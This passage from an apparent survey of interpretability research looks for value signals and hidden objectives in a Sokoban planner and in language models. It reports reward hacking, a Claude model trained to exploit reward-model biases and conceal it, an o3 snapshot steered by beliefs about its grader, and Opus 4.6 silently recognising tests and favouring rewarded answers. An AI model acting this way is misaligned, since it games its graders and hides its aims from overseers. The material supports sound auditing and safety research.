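Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations also act as an internal value function. More precisely, the activations resemble Q-values, because each one rates a move from a particular square. Targets contribute positive activation and obstacles contribute negative activation, and both spread along the path. The network generally selects the direction with the stronger activation. In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the activations more loosely as "sort of a value function".

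This signal differs from the value function for the training reward, which makes longer paths worth less. Suppose only one box is left, and the player can push it at every step and needs n steps to reach the target. The return is

11γⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹),

where 11 combines the rewards for placing the box and completing the level. With γ = 0.97, a path of 7 steps is worth about 8.5 and a path of 13 steps about 6.5. Most of this gap comes from the discount and the rest from the step penalty. The path activations appear to reflect neither. Short paths normally win because all paths grow at about the same speed, so the shortest connects first and suppresses the others.

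The team tested this explanation by writing two unfinished paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left before the target. Both paths reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher activation, and the network chose it. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. The test used a single level and a memory state that the network might never produce in ordinary play. Even so, a network that compared lengths should have chosen the shorter path both times.

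On levels much larger than those in training, activations fade as a path gets longer, and the network then fails to complete a plan. The fading seems to come from a limit on how far the network can search rather than from discounting, which would be a preference for nearby targets. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve a 40 × 40 version of the level with the dead end, which it had failed before.

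### The critic head counts what the paths ignore

The critic head's output does seem to depend on path length. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict it. Probes that used the whole map explained 97.7–99.7% of the variation, while those that used single squares explained only 41.0–79.2%. Probes that used only each channel's average over the map still explained 95.2–99.5%. If a channel is 1 on every square of a path and 0 elsewhere, its average is the number of path squares divided by the size of the map. The researchers therefore suspect that the probes were counting the squares the player will step on, a number that almost determines the remaining reward. The 2025 paper conjectures that the critic head itself counts active squares in the path channels. Such a critic would output about 8.5 and 6.5 for the two paths above, although the activations that determine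 which path is taken do not reflect the difference in length.

If this is right, the critic evaluates a plan that other parts of the network have already chosen. In CoinRun, the actor and critic learned different proxies for the coin. In Sokoban they agree about the boxes and targets, but an investigator who relied on the critic would wrongly conclude that the network chooses paths by counting steps. The evidence so far is only correlational, but one could test the conjecture by activating a few path squares in a sealed-off part of a level, where they could not affect play, and checking whether the critic's estimate falls.

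### Is it a score or only a plan?

The best evidence that the network scores paths is that the sign of an activation affects which paths remain active. Predicting moves with probes and changing them by editing the route are weaker evidence, because both would also work on a network that only stored its chosen route. In 512 levels, the team found moments when part of a path had lost more than half its activation next to a square with negative activation. When they made the negative activation positive, that part of the path kept its activation in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves and 48.9% in those for near-term moves.

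The activations may also reflect some consequences beyond whether a route connects. Editing them with the 2024 probe could redirect a box in at least one of the three alternative directions in 82.5% of cases, but the average success rate across directions was only 49.3%. The edits seemed to fail when the new direction would have trapped the box, though the researchers say this may be because they edited only one square, leaving contradictory information on the others.

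But the size of an activation also depends on factors unrelated to how good a path is. In the head-start test, the longer path was stronger because of how the straight-line kernels had extended it, and in the two-path example "down" had a built-in advantage. Once a direction has won, its high activation could just mean that the network has settled on that move, a confidence explanation that has to be ruled out for any candidate value signal. The activations are perhaps best described as degrees of commitment to each move. Obstacles reduce them, and they determine which of the competing routes the network takes.

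The value-like signals also rank only routes. All targets bring the same reward, so the network does not need to rank destinations. The closest thing to a goal is probably earlier in the network, in the weights that turn the image of a target into the start of a path. To test this, an experimenter could take what these weights usually contribute at a target, add it to the activations at an empty floor square, and see whether the network pushes boxes there. If it does, the experimenter could vary the strength of the added contribution while a real target is equally easy to reach. A gradual shift in the network's choices between the two squares would be evidence that it scores destinations too.

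### Objective or planner

The network's preference for short paths can be described in two ways. Its objective may be to get boxes onto targets by any route, with a planner that happens to find short routes first. Or its objective may include taking short routes, and the timing of the kernels serves that objective. This is another case of the ambiguity between planner and reward, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour on ordinary levels.

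The head-start experiment supports attributing the preference to the planner, because the network stopped choosing the shorter path when only the timing changed. But that timing developed under a training reward that favours short paths. Similarly, breadth-first search explores all routes one step at a time and stops when one reaches the goal. It finds a shortest path without comparing lengths, and a programmer may choose it because it finds shortest paths.

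How one divides the network into objective and planner is partly a matter of definition, but the choice affects predictions about its behaviour. Treating the path activations as the whole objective would lead one to expect no preference between long and short routes, which is wrong on most ordinary levels. A preference built into a network's dynamics can affect its behaviour as reliably as one stored in a score, but a search for scoring activations would miss it, and a harmful preference could take the same form.

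### Is the network a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network is a mesa-optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues define as requiring both a search and an explicitly represented objective. There is now good evidence for the search. The network represents several paths at once, blocked paths fade, and competition eliminates all but one of the others. This largely answers the objection that the network only extracts features, although each step of the search is still a convolution.

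The evidence that the network explicitly represents an objective is weaker. The team found no single number that rates a whole plan. The network handles each box separately, directions compete at each square, and the outcome is an equilibrium among many activations. This may be why the 2024 probes did not find a value for each plan.

If weights that favour connected paths are enough to make a network a mesa-optimiser, much simpler networks are mesa-optimisers too. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a maze-solving network that was a forerunner of the Sokoban project. The network appears to mark dead ends as negative and the two endpoints as positive, then spread both marks until only the route remains. The paper describes it as technically a learned optimiser, but one with too narrow a range of goals to be very useful for studying more capable ones. The Sokoban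 network can also abandon a failed route and choose between several that work. Calling it a mesa-optimiser is reasonable if an objective can be spread over many weights, but it does not clearly meet the original definition.

### From a harmless difference to a harmful one

The difference the team found was convenient to look for because they knew the training reward and what good play looks like, and they could label a channel by checking whether it was active where boxes later moved. Researchers looking for an unintended goal may not know what to check for. The network's design also helped, because each channel keeps the layout of the board, so a plan is visible as a path on a map. A language model has no such map, and even GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has nearly 100 times as many parameters.

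The explanation is also incomplete for this small network. It does not cover how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, and moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The unexplained part could easily include an unintended goal that matters only in rare situations.

AI systems may take over some of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave groups of AI agents the main question of Bush and colleagues' study and a trained network, but withheld the findings. The agents recovered an average of 75.8% of them. They were better at identifying concepts to probe for than at using those concepts in interventions, and they did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

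A more relevant test would use a Sokoban network that has learned a wrong goal. Researchers could train the same design on levels where every target is next to a red wall, then test it on levels where the targets are elsewhere. If the network still pushed boxes to the red wall, then under the mechanism described above, its input layers should start backward paths there. The researchers could check this in the weights.

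## Value and prediction-error signals in language models

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers. Few of these numbers mean anything to a human reader, and they aren't laid out like a board, as the Sokoban network's channels are. Researchers therefore rely heavily on probes, which have to be trained on labels. If the labels are chances of answering correctly, the probe can at best learn to predict how likely a correct answer is, whatever objective the model has learned.

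The source of the labels therefore limits which objectives a study can find. Researchers have taken labels from the training reward, rewards written into the prompt, the model's own choices, and facts about the task or the model's training data.

### Labels from the training reward

One can treat a language model as a reinforcement learner whose state is the question plus the text written so far, and whose action is the next token. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) assign a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They use almost no discounting, so the value of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Their main experiments use Qwen models already trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so this reward is close to the one used in training.

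They expected to find value information partly because a soft-optimal policy's action probabilities depend on values. They offer this only as motivation, and it is weak support because those probabilities do not determine the state value V.

Their value probe is a small two-layer network that takes all the activations in one layer of the model as input. They trained it by temporal-difference learning, which pushes its output after each token to match its output after the next, and its final output to match the actual reward. They argue that a probe trained directly on the final result could rely on fixed facts about the question. But a probe that repeated its estimate of the question's difficulty after every token would also be consistent from one token to the next.

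Xu and colleagues tested how many of the layer's numbers the probe needs. They ranked the numbers by the total size of the probe's weights on each, removed the lowest-ranked, and tested the probe before the model had written any of its answer. They measured AUC, which is the probability that a question the model will answer correctly gets a higher score than one it will get wrong, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC hardly changed even with less than 1% of the numbers left. Xu and colleagues call the remaining numbers "value neurons". The result shows that a few numbers are enough for the probe, but the other 99% might contain the same information many times over.

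The probe's forecasts are only moderately accurate. Across four models and two test sets, their average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both test sets. The probe did better at the end of a completed answer, where its AUC was mostly above 0.8.

A second probe predicts temporal-difference errors. Xu and colleagues call the numbers this probe relies on "dopamine neurons" because dopamine neurons in animals respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. At each paragraph break, they had the model finish its answer several times and used the share of correct answers as the value at that point. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed before a paragraph and 9 of 10 succeed after it, the error for that paragraph is about 0.7. They kept only paragraphs with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction. For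 one 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across layers with this threshold and 0.15 with a threshold of 0.1.

Using the probe to choose among four candidates that the model wrote for each paragraph still raised accuracy, to an average of 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. This shows that an outside procedure can use the information in the probe's predictions, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses that information.

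### What happens without the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model depends on the value neurons by setting the top 1% in a single layer to zero. The table gives the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy was 75.2% without intervention.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons from a next-token probe | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
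| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

Wanda is a standard method for estimating which parts of a network matter most, so the value neurons are clearly important. The fall to 1.2% suggests that zeroing them disrupts something more basic than the model's estimate of how well it is doing. A model that had lost only that estimate might overlook mistakes or abandon good approaches, but it should still be able to do algebra.

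The best evidence against general damage is a comparison with factual recall. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test of factual knowledge and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. However, the comparison covers only layer 2, where the intervention did the least harm on MATH500. Worked solutions also tend to be much longer than factual answers, so small errors have more chances to accumulate. If the damage spoiled one token in a thousand, a five-token answer would be unaffected 99.5% of the time and a 700-token solution only about half the time.

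Xu and colleagues describe these interventions as preliminary. They note that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and that some value neurons may just be positions with unusually large activations. Zeroing four other kinds of known outlier did much less damage, which makes the second possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Forecasting success without pursuing it

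Even if the model uses the value neurons, they may represent confidence. A student can know whether they will pass an exam without caring about the result. Xu and colleagues propose using value neurons to estimate a model's confidence before it answers. To count as a score, the signal would have to make the model prefer an option because it leads to a correct answer, and none of the ablations tests this.

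The signal also seems to predate the reward. Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the base model, before reinforcement learning, and compared its top 1% of neurons with those of two models later trained from that base. In each comparison, 28–29% of the neurons in either set were in both, against 0.5% expected by chance. A forecast of success would be useful to many kinds of model, so finding one this early is unsurprising. If the signal does predate reinforcement learning, it cannot be an objective that reinforcement learning created.

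This design could not reveal an objective other than correctness. If a model has learned to write answers that convince a grader, its activations might represent both whether an answer is correct and whether it will convince the grader. A probe trained on correctness labels learns to use the first and discount the second wherever the two disagree. The late o3 snapshot, whose behaviour followed its beliefs about the grader, would quite possibly have value neurons too, and they would look like those of a model that pursued correct answers.

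### Labels from a reward shown in the prompt

A language model can also learn by trial and error within a single prompt, without any change to its weights. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied this in Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token. In their first task, the model chooses left or right and sees an apple or an orange, then chooses left or right again and receives points. The first choice never earns points directly, so the model has to learn which fruit leads to more points. The prompt contains all previous choices and results, along with an instruction to earn as many points as possible.

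Over 100 runs of 30 episodes, Llama did better than chance and often found the best policy, but an 8-billion-parameter version did not. Demircan and colleagues fitted several learning rules to the larger model's choices. A Q-learning rule, which passes the value of later rewards back to earlier choices, had a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better). A rule based only on immediate points had 2,864, so the average run was about four times as probable under Q-learning.

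The fitted rule gives a value and a temporal-difference error at every step, and these served as labels. Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders rather than a probe trained on the labels. Sparse autoencoders learn to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a larger set. The researchers trained them without the labels, then used the labels to pick out the features that correlated best with the value and the error. This avoids the problem of a probe learning to compute the answer itself, but the labels still determine which features a researcher chooses.

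A feature in layer 34 matched the temporal-difference error best, with a correlation of 0.58. When the researchers changed the points or the effects of the choices halfway through a run, the feature jumped at the surprising moments, as the error did. When they set the feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned fewer points and its choices fitted Q-learning less well. Multiplying the feature by −10 also weakened the features in later layers that tracked values and errors.

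As a control, they zeroed the least correlated feature in the same layer, which did not worsen the fit between the model's choices and Q-learning. This is a weak control because such a feature may hardly be active during the task. A stricter control would zero a feature that is just as active and influential but tracks something else, such as which fruit the model has just seen.

In a second task, Llama read the record of a Q-learning agent navigating a 5 × 5 grid and predicted the agent's next move. Llama's predictions got worse when the researchers replaced the rewards in the record with random ones, so it was using the rewards. Zeroing four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agent's temporal-difference error also made the predictions worse, while zeroing control features had little effect. But the values in this task are the agent's, and Llama can keep track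 of them without pursuing the agent's goal.

The third task had no rewards at all. Llama read a sequence of words produced by a random walk around a hidden network of 15 nodes, and predicted the next word. Temporal-difference learning can be used here to learn how often the walk will visit each node in future:

M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′)],

where the sum adds up the discounted visits to s′ on a walk that starts from s. One feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the errors from learning this quantity, while the best match for ordinary surprise at the next word reached only 0.18. Zeroing the best feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. A temporal-difference signal can therefore exist where nothing is good or bad, and finding one is not enough to conclude that a network has a reward.

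Together, the interventions are fairly good evidence that Llama uses error-like signals to learn from its prompt. In the first task, though, the prompt also supplied the objective. To find a different objective, researchers could show the model two scores that sometimes conflict, such as points and praise from the user, and check which one the error signal tracks.

### Labels from the model's own choices

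If the labels come from what the trained model chooses, they do not assume that it pursues the training reward. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which they preferred. They put every question in both orders and sampled repeatedly. They then assumed that each outcome has a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², which gives

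P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 73% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues searched for the means and variances that best fit all the choices.

Utility functions fitted larger models' choices better, and the largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the fitted utilities from a model's activations while it read a single outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The activations therefore contain information about an outcome's utility before the model has another outcome to compare it with.

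These labels can differ from what developers intended. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that a model may deny such a preference if asked directly. They could not probe GPT-4o because its weights are not public, but researchers could use the same method on an open model to look for activations that predict its actual choices, including unwelcome ones.

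A model may prefer an outcome for what it leads to, so its utilities need not be rewards. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with short chains of events, such as working hard and then being promoted. Larger models' utilities for the earlier events were close to values calculated from rewards on the final ones. The fit was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that hard work reduced the chance of promotion. This suggests that at least some of these utilities behave like value signals.

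Preferences collected this way might be unstable. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to pick option A in either order, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit much better. But averaging would also cancel a meaningless bias toward A or B, so the better fit doesn't show which explanation is right. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, utilities were highly correlated across seven languages and across different wordings and option labels, and remained so when the prompts were filled with unrelated programming work.

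The model's utilities are robust to changes in wording, but changing the role it plays has a much larger effect. When the researchers asked a model to answer as various politicians, the correlation between two politicians' utilities ranged from 0.13 to 0.98. In free-form answers, even the largest models chose their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time. Because the utilities depend on context, a probe trained on one role's choices might not apply to another's.

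Mazeika and colleagues did not edit activations along the direction their probes found, so the probes might be detecting descriptive facts, such as whether a sentence is about poverty. Those facts could be enough to predict the choices even if the model doesn't score anything.

### A preference signal that follows the persona

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out. They fitted a utility to each task from these choices and trained a linear probe on the model's activations to predict it. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It remained above 0.8 on topics left out of training. A probe on a separate model that only encodes text predicted the utilities less well.

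They then tested whether the signal changes when the preference does. When the prompt told the model that it adored cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose, and across many such prompts the probe predicted the changes in the model's choices with a correlation of about 0.95. For a harder test, they wrote harmful and benign versions of 500 tasks and recorded Gemma's activations under its usual helpful persona and under an evil one. The table gives the average score of the harmful versions minus that of the benign ones.

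| Persona | Probe on Gemma | Probe on the text encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |

The researchers trained both probes only on the helpful persona's choices. Yet Gemma's signal reversed under the evil persona, while the text encoder's signal only shrank. The words of the conversation therefore do not easily explain the reversal.

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects Gemma's choices. They added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they varied the strength from −6% to +6% of the usual activation size, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Under six other personas, the same direction moved the chance from about 5% to 95% on average. The intervention worked best in layer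 23, whereas the probe read preferences best in layer 32, so the layer where a probe is most accurate is not necessarily the best place to intervene.

This signal meets most of the criteria for a value signal. It changes when the preference changes, it affects the choice, and the choice depends on its size. Confidence is a less convincing explanation here than it was for the value neurons. A model might well prefer tasks it expects to do well, but telling it that it loves cheese should not make it better at tasks about cheese. The signal also distinguishes true statements from false ones, so it isn't purely about preference. It may represent something broader, such as what is appropriate for the current persona to say or do.

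The probe transfers only partly between personas. Its predictions of the evil persona's utilities had a correlation of 0.24 with the actual values. This is weak, but much better than assuming that the evil persona shares the helpful persona's preferences, since the two personas' utilities had a correlation of −0.15. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences beneath all the personas. The direction seems to work more like a shared scale on which each persona places tasks differently. Reading it during ordinary conversation would show what the assistant persona prefers, but might reveal little about what the model would pursue in another role.

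### Labels from the task and the training data

Other studies use labels that involve no score. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through text mazes towards a goal square. They trained probes to predict whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. A linear probe did much worse. They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's later moves. It predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned about it, compared with 42% before the reasoning and 25% by chance.

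Probes trained on the first kind of label can find a representation of the target, and probes trained on the second kind can find a plan, but neither can find a score. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes read. When the researchers swapped activations in a single layer at the positions they had probed, the agent's moves did not change. Swapping had an effect only when done in every layer at once, and only at the tokens that describe the maze or the token just before the move.

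The same agent also seems to have a small goal it was not given. In some mazes, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, the agent collected it 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. But their categories for the contents of a square did not include a key, so the probes could not show whether the model represents the key the way it represents the goal.

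In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by filling an answer with the keywords a grader looks for. They then trained a classifier on the two copies' activations, labelling each token by the copy that produced it. They did this for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, applied the classifiers to copies trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, and compared the outputs with GPT-4o's evaluations of the answers.

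For the mixed copies, the classifier's F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.95. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the classifier flags. It can be high even if the classifier barely distinguishes hacks from other answers. For example, if GPT-4o judged 80% of a copy's answers to be hacks, flagging every answer would score 0.89. The classifier's output also rose with the proportion of hacking examples in the training data, although it levelled off for Qwen. This is better evidence that the classifier measures something that varies by degree.

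Every token from the first copy is labelled "hack", even in honest sentences, so the classifier could have learned any difference between the two copies, such as style or subject. It might be a useful alarm, especially because it works while the model is writing. But it detects behaviour that the researchers had trained into the model, and they did not test whether the activations cause the hacking. Such a signal could mark that the model is exploiting its grader without itself scoring any outcome as better than another.

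### Labelling the same states by rival objectives

A better design would label the same states by two objectives and include cases where they disagree. Suppose C is 1 when an answer is correct and 0 when it isn't, and G is 1 when the model believes the grader will approve. An internal signal might depend on both:

signal = a·C + b·G.

If the grader approves exactly the correct answers, C and G are always equal. The data then determine only the sum a + b, so a signal that only forecasts correctness looks the same as one that only scores approval. If an answer is correct but the grader will reject it, C = 1 and G = 0, so the signal equals a. Documents that change a model's beliefs about its grader, as in the contrastive-belief test, could provide such cases.

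Probes alone would probably not show which objective a model learned. A capable model may well represent both what is correct and what the grader rewards, so probes for both would succeed. The researcher therefore has to find a direction that changes the model's choices and test which of the two it tracks. The researcher should fit this direction on cases where the objectives agree, then read and edit it on cases where they conflict, using options that the model is equally confident of completing as intended. Fitting it to the model's choices in the conflicting cases would be circular, because the direction would track whichever objective those choices followed.

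Gilg and colleagues' experiment comes close to this. They trained the direction on the helpful persona and tested it where the evil persona had different preferences, and the signal followed the persona in use. But they created that conflict by prompting the model to adopt a particular persona. The experiment does not show whether the same direction would follow a goal learned in training, which may come with no such prompt.

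Researchers could run a modest first test with the useless key by placing it and the goal in opposite directions, labelling each square by its distance from both, and looking for activations that influence the agent's moves. If editing these activations changed how far the agent would detour for the key, but the agent could still find its way around walls, the researchers would have located part of an unintended goal. This case is easy because the agent's behaviour already reveals that goal. A model that hides its objective would be much harder to study, because labels taken from its choices would reflect the objective it was imitating.

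## Tests on models with a planted objective

A failed search for an objective could mean that the method is too weak or that there is nothing to find. To find out how good a method is, researchers test it on models with a planted objective.

A test on a model with a planted objective often takes the form of an auditing game. A red team trains a model to pursue an objective, a blue team has to discover it, and a judge checks that the blue team does so using the method being tested. For example, the red team might train several maze networks, each to reach a different object. The blue team could identify the objects by watching the networks play, but the judge would disallow this because it doesn't test a method for reading activations. If the method passes, the red team devises a harder case.

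The red team knows what it trained the network to do and can check the network's behaviour, but it doesn't know how the network stores the objective or whether any part of the network scores outcomes. To find out, it would need the same tools the game is meant to test. A game can therefore confirm that a method recovers the content of an objective much more easily than it can confirm that the method found where the network stores the objective.

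### Subtracting a change in the weights

One early experiment tried to directly locate where a small reinforcement learner stored its objective. The experimenter trained the network on reward A for long enough that it should have learned how its environment worked, then retrained it on reward B in the same environment. The retraining might therefore mainly change the network's objective, in which case the difference in the weights would show where the objective was stored.

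If θ_A and θ_B are the weights after the two stages, the change is Δ = θ_B − θ_A. Adding Δ to θ_A makes the network pursue B, so subtracting it might make the network avoid B:

θ* = θ_A − Δ = 2θ_A − θ_B.

The subtraction was also likely to damage the network's general competence, which would hide any new aversion to B. The experimenter therefore briefly trained the resulting network on A again, after which it showed no visible tendency to avoid B.

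The experimenter later blamed two assumptions. One was that retraining changes little except the objective. This would be plausible for a network that works out each action from a stored goal and a model of its environment, but in a network made largely of learned responses, a new reward changes the responses themselves. Retraining may also refine the network's knowledge of whatever matters for B.

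The experiment also assumed that the weights encode the objective linearly, so that subtracting the change from the original weights reverses the goal. Suppose a network's attraction to blue doors is the product of two weights, u and v. Both start at 0.1, which gives an attraction of 0.01, and retraining raises both to 1, which gives an attraction of 1. Subtracting the change of 0.9 from the original weights makes both −0.8, which gives an attraction of 0.64. The network then goes to blue doors much more readily than it did before retraining, instead of avoiding them.

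The negative result is weak evidence because the extra training on A may have erased a slight aversion to B. The weight change could still contain information about the objective, mixed with everything else that changed.

To separate the two, the experimenter proposed retraining many copies of the first network, each on a different second reward, and averaging the changes. Irrelevant changes should partly cancel. But the copies also learn different goals, so a plain average might cancel the information about the objective too. Averaging the size of each weight's change would avoid this and show which weights change whenever the reward does. Many of these weights would probably still belong to learned responses. Retraining more copies on A in new levels would help identify weights that change even when the reward stays the same.

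### A hidden objective in a language model

In a more elaborate test, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believes reward models score highly (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). A reward model is a neural network used as a grader, usually in place of human raters.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how this objective was trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model was first trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing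 so.

The five remaining biases can help to distinguish an objective from a set of habits, because a model that pursues high scores has a reason to act on them, whereas a model with 47 separate habits does not. Anthropic later made an open replica of the model, tested how its behaviour generalised, and concluded that the replica had internalised the objective.

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*.

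Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that replayed it many times. A single agent won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. These figures may be somewhat high, since the researchers also used this game to develop the agents.

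Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning, but the model's internal features seem to have helped mainly by leading agents to the data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the earlier agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on a corpus that lacked the invented documents. The features may therefore have worked as an elaborate way of searching for incriminating text, which might not exist when the objective is unintended.

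### Differences left by fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after training works better with activations than it did with weights, at least for finding out what the training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed the same 10,000 pieces of random web text to a fine-tuned model and to the original. They took the difference in activations in the middle layer,

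δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original),

and averaged it over the texts separately for each of the first five tokens.

They interpreted δ by inserting it into a short prompt to see which words the model then predicted, and by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method gave words such as "Culinary", and the second turned its answers into recipes. For another model, which had acquired a preference for cats by training only on lists of numbers, the most likely word under the first method was "cat".

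The researchers gave this information to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Agents without the information could only chat with the models.

| Agent | Identified the broad subject | Identified it in detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

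The gains are large, but few of these models had anything like a goal. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice and six played a word-guessing game. The useful part of δ was also a constant shift, present even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. A score has to differ between good and bad options, so a constant shift can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning without being the signal that ranks options.

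Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its training loss by always representing baking, whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with those of the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

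Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the traces. With equal amounts of web text and the original training data, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially one small Llama model. Broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no detectable trace. A method that succeeds on narrowly fine-tuned models might therefore fail on models that acquired an objective during ordinary training.

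### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in words without anyone having to choose a list of candidate objectives. It consists of two copies of the audited model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector h and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to recover the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both to minimise the average squared error

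E‖h − reconstruction(text)‖².

The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when its text allows a better reconstruction. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by another Claude model and penalised large departures from that style. The text still contains invented details. For example, the text for a passage on Korean historical records included the name of a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Broad themes and statements that recur over several tokens are more reliable than details. But the researchers could check only statements about the input, so the error rate for statements about the model's own reasoning is unknown.

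The researchers used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian even before any obvious cue in the question. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

The explanations also indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26% of problems in a standard programming benchmark and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Knowing this helps auditors interpret a model's behaviour, but the model's belief that it is being tested is not an objective.

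Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 with a prompt like the one in the work on reward-seeking, where the user asks for an odd number but a line of code rewards even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations of its activations did. The researchers edited these explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference at a single token of the prompt. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change.

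The edit replaced "reward" with "penalty" and left the numbers unchanged, so it seems to have changed a belief that the choice depends on. If Opus was pursuing reward here, the edit changed what it thought would earn reward, and the part of the model that makes reward attractive is still unknown. The effect did not appear in the publicly available version of the model, and small changes to the prompt could change whether Opus gave even numbers at all.

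### The hidden-objective game without training data

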